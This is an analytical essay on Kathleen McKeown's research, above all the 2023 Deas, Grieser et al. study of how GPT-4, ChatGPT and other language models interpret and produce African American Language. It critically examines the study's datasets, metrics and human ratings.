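# Kathleen McKeown's tests of language models on African American Language

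## African American Language and McKeown's work on it before 2023

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar. Many, but not all, African Americans speak it, as do some other people. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) tested how well six large language models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, interpret and produce AAL compared with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety that American schools teach as standard. They found that the models' WME was closer to human reference texts than their AAL was, and that the models often failed to keep the meaning and tone of AAL when turning it into WME.

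Nicholas Deas was a doctoral student of the paper's last author, Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University. McKeown had worked with texts in AAL since at least 2016, at first because the social media posts she wanted to analyse were written in it.

### The grammar of AAL

AAL, like WME, has a grammar, which linguists describe by working out the rules that speakers follow rather than prescribing the rules that schools enforce. According to ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon guide that pairs each pattern with recorded speech, AAL's rich system of tense and aspect is what most sets it apart. Tense places an event in time, while aspect marks, for example, whether the event is over or keeps happening.

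Six features matter for the 2023 study. (The copula, in the first row, is the form of "to be" that links a subject to what the speaker says about it.)

| Feature | AAL example | Meaning in WME |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped copula | She at work. | She is at work. |
| Habitual *be* | He be running. | He runs regularly. |
| Remote past *been* | She been married. | She has been married for a long time. |
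| Future *gone* | I'm gone do it later. | I'm going to do it later. |
| Existential *it* | It's a store on the corner. | There is a store on the corner. |
| Multiple negation | He ain't see nothing. | He didn't see anything. |

Several of these are easy to misread because every word in them is also a WME word. A reader who takes "he be running" for a careless "he is running" misunderstands it, since the AAL sentence describes a habit and doesn't indicate whether he is running now. WME needs an adverb such as "always" to express the same meaning. Speakers stress remote past *been*, but ordinary spelling doesn't show the stress. A WME reader will tend to assume a missing "has" and miss the meaning of "for a long time". Multiple negation is common in many varieties of English, but AAL speakers can carry it across clauses, as in ORAAL's example "I wasn't sure that nothing wasn't going to come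 up". Using *ain't* for "didn't", as in the table, is probably unique to AAL.

Jessi Grieser, the linguist among the 2023 authors, had found that African American speakers discussing race-related issues may also use AAL grammar to draw attention to race without mentioning it. Rewriting their words in WME could therefore preserve every fact and still lose part of what they conveyed.

Other authors call the variety African American English (AAE) or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and contrast it with Standard American English (SAE). Deas and colleagues avoid these names because calling one variety "standard" implies that the other is non-standard. The name "White Mainstream English" also makes clear whose norms the taught variety follows. Deas and colleagues took this practice from April Baker-Bell's work on Black language in schools and from H. Samy Alim and Geneva Smitherman's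 book on race and language. This was a change for McKeown, because she and her co-authors still used AAE, SAE and "nonstandard English" in 2020.

### Two kinds of harm

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on "bias" in language systems and found that many never explained whom the systems' behaviour harmed, or how. They sorted the papers using an existing distinction between allocational and representational harm. A system does allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. It does representational harm when it portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

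Deas and colleagues apply both terms to language models. They treat the model itself as the resource, so a model that works worse for AAL speakers is an unfair allocation. A model that produces stereotyped or offensive AAL does representational harm. The first application departs slightly from the 2020 survey, which classed differences in system performance between groups as representational harm. This difference in labels matters less than the survey's complaint that researchers often justify a measurement by later effects they imagine but never measure. Thirty of the 146 papers surveyed gave allocational harm as a motive, and four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Some of this criticism applies to the 2023 study, because Deas and colleagues cite uses in medicine and mental health, while their two tasks test general language ability. They acknowledge that tests of specific uses might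 show different trends.

### What researchers knew by 2022

Much of the early evidence rests on one collection of tweets. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, matched 59.2 million tweets from 2013 to the US census areas where they were sent. They fitted a statistical model that linked words to the racial make-up of those areas. They then drew a corpus of 830,000 tweets, which later researchers call TwitterAAE, from users to whom the model gave at least an 80% probability of using words associated with African American areas. Habitual *be* was about 12 times as frequent there as in a matching corpus aligned with white users, and future *gone* about 14 times. Programs that identify a text's language or parse its grammar did worse on the African American corpus. The corpus is a good proxy for AAL, but only a proxy, because the method infers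 dialect from neighbourhood and vocabulary without asking users what they speak.

Speech recognition showed a similar gap. Allison Koenecke and co-authors reported in 2020 that five prominent systems, from companies including Google, Amazon and Apple, made more errors on average when transcribing African American speakers than white ones. Programs that detect toxic language rated tweets with AAL features as more offensive than tweets without them. Some of that error probably came from the human labels the programs learn from. Blodgett and colleagues' survey describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and co-authors, in which annotators who were told about possible dialect differences before labelling tweets were significantly less likely to call tweets with AAL features offensive.

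Unlike these programs, GPT-2, an early forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, writes text. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*. They took tweets of at least 15 words from TwitterAAE, kept only those with at least a 99.9% probability of being AAVE, and paid crowd workers to rewrite each one in SAE with the same intent. This gave them 2,019 pairs. Native AAVE speakers judged 90% of a sample of 156 pairs to be equivalent in intent. The researchers then cut the last five words from both versions, gave GPT-2 the rest, and compared the first five words it added with the five they had cut.

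They first used three off-the-shelf programs to score the sentiment of the endings from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They reported DistilBERT's scores separately and averaged those from VADER and TextBlob.

| Average sentiment | AAVE | SAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, original endings | −0.144 | 0.007 | 0.150 |
| DistilBERT, GPT-2's endings | −0.077 | −0.040 | 0.037 |
| VADER and TextBlob, original endings | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.045 |
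| VADER and TextBlob, GPT-2's endings | 0.144 | 0.191 | 0.047 |

GPT-2's endings to AAVE tweets scored lower than its endings to SAE tweets on both measures, and later authors usually cite the study for this result. But the programs also scored the human AAVE endings lower, although the two versions of a tweet were supposed to mean the same, so at least part of the gap seems to come from the programs themselves. By DistilBERT's scores, the gap between GPT-2's endings was only a quarter of the gap between the human ones. The other two programs' results give more support to the charge of bias if one counts negative endings instead of averaging scores. These programs classed about 20% of the human endings as negative in both varieties, but 32.7% of GPT-2's AAVE endings and 25.7% of its SAE endings.

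The judgments of quality are more persuasive. Crowd workers preferred GPT-2's SAE ending in 54.5% of comparisons and its AAVE ending in 32.8%, with ties making up the rest. They also thought the SAE ending fitted its context better, by 48.7% to 36.7%. Groenwold and colleagues chose these workers by approval record and US location but did not require them to know AAVE, so some may have rated AAVE endings lower because they did not understand them. A comparison with the original human endings partly addresses this concern. When shown the human endings, 48% of the workers picked the SAE one as more likely machine-made and 31% picked the AAVE one. When shown GPT-2's endings, 37.3% picked the SAE one and 42.1% picked the AAVE one. Unfamiliarity with AAVE should have affected both sets of judgments, but workers picked the AAVE ending more often only when GPT-2 had written it.

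Measures of word overlap with the original endings mostly showed the same pattern, though weakly. The difference was statistically significant on two of three versions of ROUGE, a score for shared words and phrases, and on no version of BLEU, a similar score from machine translation.

The design does not show whether GPT-2 understood the tweets. Many endings would fit any opening, so a model can write a bland one without understanding the opening. The 2023 rewriting task constrains a model much more, because the rewrite must keep the meaning of the whole text.

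### McKeown's route to the question

McKeown studied comparative literature at Brown University and received her doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 1982. Her early research was on language generation, which involves getting a computer to choose words and build sentences, and she later worked mostly on summarization. Columbia University's profile *Kathleen R. McKeown* also lists social media analysis among her interests and describes her focus as using data to address societal problems. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2025, as Young (2025) reported for the university in *A Linguist of Algorithms*.

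McKeown's work on AAL began with Desmond Patton, a social work scholar then at Columbia who later co-authored the 2023 study. From 2016 they worked on tweets by Gakirah Barnes, a Chicago gang member who had died, and by Barnes's most frequent contacts. Social workers labelled the posts for expressions such as loss and aggression, and computer scientists built programs to predict the labels. The researchers hoped that someone could step in before grief turned into retaliation. Much of the difficulty was in the language. In *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, a paper from the same group, Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018) wrote that African American English had "very little core NLP tool support" (NLP, or natural language processing, is the computer analysis of human language).

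A program could also score well on such posts for bad reasons. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019), Zhong, Chen and colleagues, including Patton and McKeown, examined a state-of-the-art classifier of aggression. They found that it often based its predictions on words like "a" and "on", so it could flag someone with no aggressive intentions. The group asked domain experts to highlight the words that justified each label, then used these highlights to build models that relied much less on irrelevant words. In 2020, Patton and co-authors argued more broadly that researchers who process such data must understand its context and how their systems will affect the people concerned. Deas and colleagues (2023) cite that work when they warn that a model that understands AAL better could also make it easier for police to monitor Black people online.

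In *Towards Augmenting Lexical Resources for Slang and African American English* (December 2020), Hwang, Frey and McKeown set out to infer the meanings of unfamiliar words from the words used around them. They represented each word as a list of numbers derived from its use in a large body of text, then used an algorithm to group words with similar numbers. If *talmbout* ("talking about") is grouped with words that a researcher knows, those words can suggest its meaning.

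They used WordNet, a standard database of English synonyms, to check the groups and found that it lacked 93% of the TwitterAAE words, compared with 7.9% of the words in a sample of mid-century American fiction. The 93% figure needs careful interpretation because WordNet omits pronouns and prepositions, and tweets are full of names and typing errors. They also report only 4.3% for the Chicago gang tweets, which is strange because they call those tweets the harder of the two collections to understand.

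Their explanation of how missing words affect an automatic score is more useful. They measured recall, the share of a word's known relatives that the algorithm had placed in its group. A word missing from the database has only itself as a known relative, so it gets perfect recall whatever group it lands in, and the database's gaps in the dialect therefore raised the score.

Hwang and colleagues therefore asked people to split each group into as few sets of related words as they could. They scored the result as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the number of words divided by the number of sets. An expert from Columbia's School of Social Work judged a few groups from each collection, because crowd workers would not have known the words. The average score was 0.96 for 14 groups from the gang tweets and 0.83 for 12 from TwitterAAE. Hwang and colleagues took both as signs of high quality, which is generous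 for TwitterAAE because a group cannot split into more sets than it has words, so x is at least 1 and the score cannot fall below about 0.73. The expert split all 12 TwitterAAE groups into at least two sets.

Around the same time, McKeown described where this work was heading in an interview with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, for his video series *Heroes of NLP*. Her episode probably dates from the second half of 2020, because she spoke of Black Lives Matter and COVID-19 as still under way, and the Allen Institute for AI's *Videos* list dates another episode to 13 October 2020.

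Ng asked McKeown about her use of texts from the Black community in Harlem. She replied that she and a social work researcher were starting to study the emotions people express in response to such events, and were bringing in a linguist who worked on what she called African American vernacular. They had begun with a website where people could post about their experiences. She wanted to learn how people express emotion in that variety, including the trauma of seeing what has happened to "other people who are like you", and how this differs from standard American English. She hoped this knowledge would help develop unbiased algorithms. She traced the bias to training data, because developers had built their systems on the language of news, such as the *Wall Street Journal*.

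She made no claim in the interview about how well any language model handled AAL, but she did criticize the automatic measures used for summarization and translation. She said everybody knew they were "really flawed" and people kept using them out of habit. She doubted that half a point of ROUGE made any real difference, and wanted researchers to spend more time reading their systems' output. Three years later, she and her co-authors used ROUGE alongside ratings by people who spoke AAL.

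## How the 2023 study was set up

Deas and colleagues presented their study in Singapore in December 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. They gave the models two tasks. In counterpart generation, a model rewrites an AAL text in WME or a WME text in AAL. In masked span prediction, it fills in words missing from a text in either variety. Both tasks need pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in each variety, so the researchers first built a collection of them.

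### The texts and their counterparts

AAL varies by region and setting, so Deas and colleagues combined tweets from TwitterAAE with texts from other sources. They took linguistic interviews from the University of Oregon's *CORAAL*, a public corpus that covered over 220 speakers by June 2023. They collected posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/BlackPeopleTwitter, using only threads limited to Black users and other people of colour. For hip-hop lyrics, they chose three songs by each of nine Black artists and treated each line as a text.

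The remaining texts came from the research on grief that McKeown had mentioned to Ng. Pandemic PACT's grant database entry, *Automatically Understanding and Identifying Digital Expression of Black Grief*, lists her as principal investigator of a $1.2 million National Science Foundation award starting in 2021. Her team, which included Patton and Grieser, wanted to build tools that could automatically find expressions of grief in social media posts. Social workers and health professionals could then use the tools in treatment programmes, according to Young's *Bringing People Together by Training Machines to Better Understand Our Differences* (2022). In 2022 the researchers held ten focus groups on grief and loss in Harlem's African American community. Most participants were college-educated professionals, and their transcripts contained fewer AAL features than any other source.

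Deas and colleagues drew 62 texts from each source, 50 for testing and 12 as examples for the models. They gave texts with more AAL features a better chance of selection, using a program that searched for *ain't*, dropped copulas, habitual *be* and similar patterns. The search was rough, and some of the selected texts contain no AAL features. The pattern for existential *it*, for example, also matches "it was a mistake", which is ordinary WME.

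Four students aged 20 to 28, three in linguistics and one in social work, then rewrote the texts in WME. All were African American and native speakers of AAL. They were told to standardize spelling, keep profanity (and restore it where the writer had censored it), and avoid unnecessary changes. They could also mark a text as having no reasonable counterpart, which removed 26 of the 372 texts and left 346 pairs.

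In one pair, the AAL text is "It used to be broken controllers" and the WME counterpart is "There used to be broken controllers". Only one word differs, but a reader who takes *it* for an ordinary pronoun will look for something it refers to.

| Source | Pairs | Average words, AAL | Average words, WME | Word overlap (ROUGE-1, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 60 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 85.3 |
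| Reddit posts | 61 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 81.2 |
| Tweets | 58 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 65.9 |
| Linguistic interviews | 56 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 84.1 |
| Focus groups | 54 | 29.2 | 27.0 | 71.4 |
| Hip-hop lyrics | 57 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 67.8 |
| All | 346 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 77.4 |

The focus groups had the fewest AAL features, yet their WME versions differ more from the originals than the interviews' WME versions do. The focus groups' WME versions are also shorter than the originals. The annotators seem to have tidied up the speech as well as changing its variety. In one published pair, the rewrite drops an opening "Like, oh, and". Some of the difference between the two versions in a pair is therefore a difference between speech and writing.

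To measure how far the annotators agreed, Deas and colleagues had all four rewrite the 72 example texts and had each two of them share some of the others. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average distance between two people's rewrites of the same text, and D_e is the average distance between rewrites of different texts. The distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one rewrite into the other. Alpha was 0.80, so rewrites of the same text were about a fifth as far apart as rewrites of different texts. This is not the share of texts on which the annotators agreed, although Deas and colleagues call it "80% agreement". It is also less impressive than it looks, because two people who avoid unnecessary changes will both stay close to the original, and so to each other. If both copied the original, alpha would be 1. Deas and colleagues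 cite *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) for the general formula. Braylan, Alonso and Lease credit it to Krippendorff and warn that the acceptable level of alpha varies greatly with the task and the measure of distance.

### Rewriting a text in the other variety

The study tested four models on the rewriting task: OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Flan-T5, a smaller Google model trained to follow instructions. For each text, the OpenAI models received a prompt that began with a one-line instruction to translate "African American Vernacular English into Standard American English", or the reverse. The prompt then gave four example pairs, drawn at random from the 72, followed by the text itself. Deas and colleagues objected to the older names but used them in the prompt because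 the names are more common in the literature and were more predictable to the GPT models. They gave no further guidance because they wanted to see what the models tended to do without it.

McKeown and her colleagues tested Flan-T5 both as released and after fine-tuning, or further training, on all 72 example pairs. That was 18 times as many examples as any one prompt to an OpenAI model contained. The examples and the test texts may also have overlapped, since the pair about broken controllers appears both in the paper's sample prompt and among the texts that the models had to rewrite. If they did overlap, some models had been given some of the answers in advance, and the fine-tuned Flan-T5 would have benefited the most.

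The reference text for judging a model's output was the annotators' version when the model turned AAL into WME, and the original AAL when it turned the annotators' WME into AAL.

Deas and colleagues test whether language models understand African American Language (AAL) by having them rewrite it in White Mainstream English (WME). Models write WME fluently, so if a model's WME reads well but has a different meaning from the AAL text, they conclude that the model misinterpreted the AAL. A bad rewrite from WME into AAL doesn't show that a model misunderstands AAL, because the model might understand AAL and still write it badly.

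The inference is reasonable, but a model can understand something and still fail to convey it. It may interpret "Standard American English" as a request for formal prose and make the tone more neutral. The researchers also told the annotators, but not the models, to keep profanity. This problem affects tone more than meaning. A formal rewrite can still be accurate, and politeness would not easily explain a rewrite that changes who did what.

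### Scoring the rewrites

The simplest score is ROUGE-1, which Lin defined in *ROUGE* as the share of the reference's words that also appear in the new text. Suppose a model has to put "It used to be broken controllers" into WME and returns it unchanged. The reference, "There used to be broken controllers", has six words, and five of them appear in the model's answer, so ROUGE-1 is 5/6, or 83 out of 100, even though the model missed the only word that needed translating. Copying every text in the collection would score about 77, the average overlap between the AAL and WME versions.

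ROUGE-1 also ignores word order. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and both "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" match three of its four words. Deas and colleagues therefore also used ROUGE-L, which counts the longest series of matching words in the same order. The first sentence scores 75 on ROUGE-L and the second scores 50.

Neither score gives credit for a good paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". Older overlap measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the better paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on its context. It then pairs each list with the most similar list from the other text and averages the similarities.

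This helps with synonyms, but it means using one language model to evaluate another. In *Identifying and Understanding Digital Expressions of Black Grief*, McKeown told Columbia's Data Science Institute that the vast majority of language-processing models are trained on Standard American English. An evaluating model trained that way may represent AAL words less accurately than WME words.

Models also tend to remove "toxic" words when they rewrite a text, so Deas and colleagues counted these words before and after to calculate the percentage removed. They also separated the texts with toxic words from those without, to check whether removing the words explained any loss of meaning.

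The count uses a word list from *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021). The list includes swear words, slurs, some of them reclaimed by the groups they once insulted, and neutral words such as "female" and "Muslim". Zhou and colleagues divided it into categories because many of the words are harmless in context, and people often swear to express closeness or emotion. A single count loses those distinctions. McKeown's group already knew about this problem, as Young describes how its earlier models had treated the N-word as aggressive until Patton explained its other uses among Black speakers. In the 2023 study, "toxic" means only that a word is on the list. Even the annotators, who were told to keep profanity, reduced the average from 0.33 listed words per text to 0.25.

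The human ratings come closest to measuring understanding. Deas and colleagues sampled 100 texts and asked the same four annotators to rate the models' rewrites, mixed with human versions, from 1 to 5 on four questions:

- Did a person or a model probably write this?
- How well does it match the intended variety?
- How accurately does it reflect the meaning of the original?
- How accurately does it reflect the tone?

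No annotator rated a text if they had written its counterpart. The researchers left "meaning" and "tone" undefined so that annotators would apply their own understanding of the words. This suits a question about how speakers receive a text, but it also means that two annotators could score the same fault differently.

### Predicting missing words

Masked span prediction resembles the test that Groenwold and colleagues gave GPT-2, except that the missing words can come from anywhere in the text and vary in number. Deas and colleagues removed random stretches averaging two words. In separate runs, they removed noun phrases and verb phrases. They ran the experiment five times with new random choices, but only once for GPT-3.

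Deas and colleagues scored the models by perplexity, which depends on the probability a model gives to the words that were removed. If a model gives one missing word a probability of 1/4 and the next 1/16, its perplexity is the square root of 4 × 16, or 8. A model that gave both words a probability of 1 would score 1. They also measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few candidates and high when it spreads the probability evenly.

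These calculations need the model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not supply for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The task therefore covers only GPT-3 and two older models, Google's T5 and Facebook's BART, both trained partly by restoring missing text. All the evidence about the chat models, which most people used, comes from the rewriting task.

Perplexity is also an indirect measure of understanding, since a reader can find a phrase unexpected and still know what it means. Grammar may contribute to the gap as well. WME requires words such as "is" in "she is working", which are easy to guess, while AAL can leave them out. Perplexity averages over all the missing words, so those easy guesses will tend to lower the WME figure.

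### Can scores in the two varieties be compared?

Much of the study depends on comparing a score for AAL with a score for WME. In *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020) argue that overlap scores can't be compared in this way across languages. One language may need more words than another to express the same thing, and a tokenizer, the program that divides text into units for a model, may split the two languages differently. Some languages are also harder to generate, even when no translation is involved. In their experiments with English and 20 other European languages, overlap scores were higher on average for translation into English, although the models transferred slightly more information when translating out of English.

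Deas and colleagues reply that their two varieties are close enough to avoid these problems. The AAL and WME texts are almost equal in length and similar in vocabulary diversity, and the same tokenizer handles both. They cite Bugliarello and colleagues for the importance of vocabulary diversity in the language a system writes, but that study found a significant link with diversity in the language a system translates from. The mistake matters little, because if the two varieties are similarly diverse, it makes no difference which one the model starts from.

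Their reply does not address spelling. The annotators standardized it in the WME references, but the AAL references keep each writer's own spelling. One AAL reference has "dats thee" for "that's the". A model could write good AAL, spell those words differently and lose credit for both. Even a fluent AAL speaker would probably score lower on word overlap in AAL than in WME, so part of any ROUGE gap between the two does not measure the models' ability. Human raters can recognize a different spelling of the same word, which is a good reason to give their judgments more weight.

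### Raters, context and everyday use

The ratings came from four students, who cannot represent every region and generation of AAL speakers. The students had also written the references, following rules that the models never received, and may have marked down rewrites that broke those rules. They did not rate their own texts, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still shared an idea of what a good counterpart looks like. They could also misjudge authorship. In one published example, AAL written by a person received the lowest possible score for human-likeness.

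The texts are short and presented without context. "Now they sayin' juice left some heads cracked" could be about a drink or a person called Juice, and only the surrounding lines would show which. Reddit posts often respond to a tweet that the model is not given. Some apparent failures to understand AAL may therefore be due to missing context, and a human reader outside the conversation would have the same trouble.

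Neither task resembles ordinary chatbot use. A person who asks a medical question in AAL wants a correct answer. A model might give one even if it can't translate the question or write AAL, or it might translate the question well and still give worse advice.

### Surveillance and access to the data

Deas and colleagues warn about police surveillance but also name possible benefits, such as emergency-room notes that fully convey an African American patient's pain. They add that their findings might help someone train a model to write AAL, although they were mainly interested in how models interpret it.

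For these reasons they did not put the collection online for anyone to download. Researchers must sign an agreement and intend to use the data for ethical research. The restriction makes the results harder for outsiders to check. It does little to prevent surveillance by anyone who already has access to social media posts, since the tweets and Reddit comments came from existing public sources. But it controls access to the WME counterparts, which could help train a system to interpret such posts.

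## What the 2023 study found

In the clearest result from Deas and colleagues, human raters judged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, kept the meaning very well when it rewrote WME as AAL. It did worse in the other direction, although models write WME more easily. These results describe the models of 2023, which their makers have since replaced.

### Meaning lost between AAL and WME

| Average rating for meaning (1 to 5) | AAL version | WME version | AAL minus WME |
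|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.51 | 4.53 | −0.02 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.67 | 3.96 | 0.71 |

The raters gave the human texts almost the same score whether they judged the original AAL against its WME counterpart or the reverse, so a general habit of marking WME versions down does not explain GPT-4's lower score for WME. Since GPT-4 writes WME fluently, the most plausible explanation is that it misread the AAL, which makes the meaning ratings the study's strongest evidence.

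The gap of 0.71 probably overstates the problem, because GPT-4's AAL scored higher than the AAL that people had written. The annotators had produced the WME from the AAL and sometimes left something out, whereas GPT-4 started from the WME and could stay close to it. In one pair, the original AAL ends with "too" but the annotator's WME doesn't, and the raters gave the original 2 out of 5 for meaning and GPT-4's version 5. A fairer measure of misreading is the difference in score between GPT-4's WME and the annotators' WME, which is 0.57.

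GPT-4's WME rewrites averaged close to 4, which means "accurate" on the raters' scale. That average can include many good rewrites and a few badly wrong ones. It supports the claim that GPT-4 misread some AAL. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, summarize the 2023 study as showing that models "routinely fail" to preserve meaning and tone, which is a stronger claim than GPT-4's ratings justify.

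The differences between the two directions are unlikely to be due to chance. For each of the four rating questions, Deas and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between AAL and WME in at least two of the four models. At least eight of the 16 comparisons were therefore significant, while chance alone would produce about one. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), a separate test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also found poorer comprehension of varieties other than "standard" English, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

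The results for tone are less consistent. Deas and colleagues conclude that models lose both meaning and tone when they turn AAL into WME, but the raters thought ChatGPT kept the tone better when writing WME than when writing AAL.

### Does the removal of swear words explain the loss?

GPT-4 removed about 84% of the words on the study's toxic-word list when it turned African American Language (AAL) into White Mainstream English (WME), and about 21% when it turned WME into AAL. The annotators' WME versions had only about a quarter fewer listed words than the original AAL. A faithful rewrite from WME into AAL would therefore have added listed words.

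The removal of these words does not fully explain the lower meaning scores, because the gap between AAL and WME persisted in texts that had none to remove. GPT-4's gap was 1.29 points in texts with listed words and 0.56 in texts without them. Together with the overall gap of 0.71, these figures imply that only about a fifth of the rated texts, or roughly 20, contained a listed word. Most of the overall gap would remain without those texts.

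Deas and colleagues are right that toxic words cannot be the only cause. They also say the comparison confirms that models have difficulty interpreting AAL features, but this is a stronger claim, because raters may also have penalized overly formal wording in texts without profanity. It is also unclear whether profanity itself widened the gap in the texts that contained it, because the tweets have the most listed toxic words of any source and distinctive AAL features also seem to be more frequent in them.

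### What the models misread

Deas and colleagues report that the models seemed to interpret *ain't*, double negation and habitual *be* correctly but struggled with many other features. They had particular trouble with what linguists call camouflaged words, which look like White Mainstream English but mean something else in African American Language. This part of the study is an expert reading of examples, and the paper does not count successes and failures for each feature.

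The best example is "It used to be broken controllers", where *it* means "there". GPT-4 wrote "It used to be that controllers would break", which means that controllers tended to break. This is good WME, and the raters gave it full marks for matching the variety but only 1.5 for meaning. The original contains nothing impolite, so politeness can't explain the error. GPT-4 seems to have treated *it* as part of the phrase "it used to be that".

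Deas and colleagues report that no model interpreted existential *it* correctly, but the raters did not always penalize the error. GPT-3 wrote "It used to be malfunctioning controllers", which keeps the *it*, and received 4.5 for meaning. Flan-T5 returned the original sentence unchanged and received 1.5. The two answers differ by one synonym, so the averages deserve more trust than any single rating.

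The example for remote past *been* is less convincing. The AAL text reads "been wilding since a juvi, she was a good girl", and the annotator wrote "I was wild since I was a juvenile". ChatGPT began its version with "I have been behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention". Deas and colleagues count "have been" as an error, reasoning that the AAL *been* places the start of the behaviour in the distant past.

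But AAL also has an unstressed *been*, which is close to WME "have been" without the "have". The linguist Lisa Green points out that a time phrase cannot modify remote past *been* or the length of the period it refers to. In the study's example, "since a juvi" gives the start of the period, so the *been* is probably unstressed and "have been" is probably correct. If the annotator understood the line correctly, ChatGPT's mistake is translating "a juvi", meaning a young person, as a place of detention, which gives the speaker a criminal past. ChatGPT also makes the line stiffer by replacing "wilding" with "behaving recklessly", a phrase few people who say "wilding" would use.

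The study probably had few chances to test remote past *been*. *Range in the Use and Realization of BIN in African American English* (2022) reports only 20 uses of it in the whole CORAAL interview collection, and 122 cases where speakers expressed the same meaning with *been* and a time phrase. The program that Deas and colleagues used to find AAL features could not separate the two, because it looked for any *been* without an auxiliary verb before it.

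Other errors involve vocabulary. In "he faded", the speaker has dropped "is", and *faded* means "high". Flan-T5 left the phrase unchanged, so a WME reader would take it for the past tense of "fade". In another example, the speaker used an N-word to refer to himself, much as one might use "a guy" in "let a guy know". The annotator translated it as "me", but GPT-4 removed the word and treated it as a reference to somebody else. Deas and colleagues compare this to what they would expect of a white speaker, who might recognize a "bad word" without understanding its grammatical function. A count of toxic words cannot show that removing the word and losing its meaning were part of the same error.

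De Timmerman and colleagues criticize the study for taking single utterances from interviews and focus groups without the surrounding conversation. The missing context may explain some of the errors. For example, the text about "wilding" has no subject, so the annotator had to supply "I".

The claim that models understood habitual *be* also deserves some doubt. One AAL text begins "that shit be crazy", which the annotator rendered as "is often crazy". All four models dropped the idea of "often"; GPT-4 wrote "That situation is crazy". The raters still gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT 4.5 for meaning, the same as the annotator, so the ratings may not reflect some misreadings. When translating from WME into AAL, GPT-4 turned "i diss in my freestyle rhyme" into "I be dissin'", the form the original writer had used. It evidently had some knowledge of the feature, even if it did not always carry the meaning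 over into WME.

### How convincing was the models' AAL?

For every model except Flan-T5, the raters judged the WME to be more human-like than the AAL and closer to the intended variety. Some of the models' AAL is plainly overdone. One original text differs from its WME counterpart only by omitting "is". When ChatGPT rewrote the counterpart, it produced "Da numba one top thang be causin' errythang, ya feel me?" The raters gave this 5 for resembling AAL but 1 for both human-likeness and meaning. GPT-3 respelled many of the same words and added "know'msayin?" at the end. These caricatures illustrate the study's concern about stereotyped AAL better than any average score does.

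For resemblance to AAL, GPT-4's AAL averaged 4.05 and real AAL averaged 4.00. GPT-4's AAL scored lower than its WME, but this does not show that GPT-4 wrote AAL badly, because real AAL did no better by this measure. Real AAL may have missed full marks because some of the texts contain few or no AAL features, and because raters saw them out of context.

### Word overlap and the reward for copying

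Every model's WME output was closer to the reference texts than its AAL output was, but the gap varied widely. On ROUGE-1, GPT-3 scored 56.5 for AAL and 69.5 for WME, ChatGPT scored 56.2 and 61.6, and GPT-4 scored 67.7 and 68.9. The AAL references keep their writers' own spelling, which could by itself account for GPT-4's gap of 1.2 points. Spelling is a poor explanation for GPT-3's gap of 13 points, because GPT-4 was scored against the same references and came much closer to them.

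A program that returned every text unchanged would score 77.4, higher than any of these models. Deas and colleagues interpret the gap between the models' output and the references as a sign that the task is difficult for the models, but good paraphrases also lower the score. In the example about the broken controllers, GPT-3's version scores 67 on ROUGE-1, while Flan-T5, which returned the sentence unchanged, scores 83, although the raters much preferred GPT-3's version for meaning.

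Researchers had already met this problem with BLEU, another measure of word overlap. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) reports that, in a test of changing the sentiment of Yelp reviews, unchanged sentences scored far higher than the best models' rewrites. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (2018) describes a similar problem in text simplification, where sentences close or identical to the input receive high scores.

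This matters most for Flan-T5, which had the best overlap scores in both directions. Deas and colleagues attribute its lead to fine-tuning. Flan-T5 probably learned from the 72 training pairs to leave most words unchanged, since the two sides of a typical pair are largely the same. In at least four of the published examples, it returned its input unchanged. Two of these were WME sentences that it was supposed to turn into AAL, and the raters gave both full marks on every question, including resemblance to AAL. Copying may also explain why Flan-T5 was the exception on human-likeness, because a person wrote the copied sentences.

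Removing swear words also affects overlap. In texts with listed swear words, GPT-4's AAL scored 7.8 points higher than its WME. The annotators had kept the profanity in their WME references, so GPT-4 lost a match each time it removed a swear word. For the models in general, WME's advantage was larger in texts without listed words, so profanity doesn't explain that advantage, and in GPT-4's case it partly hides it.

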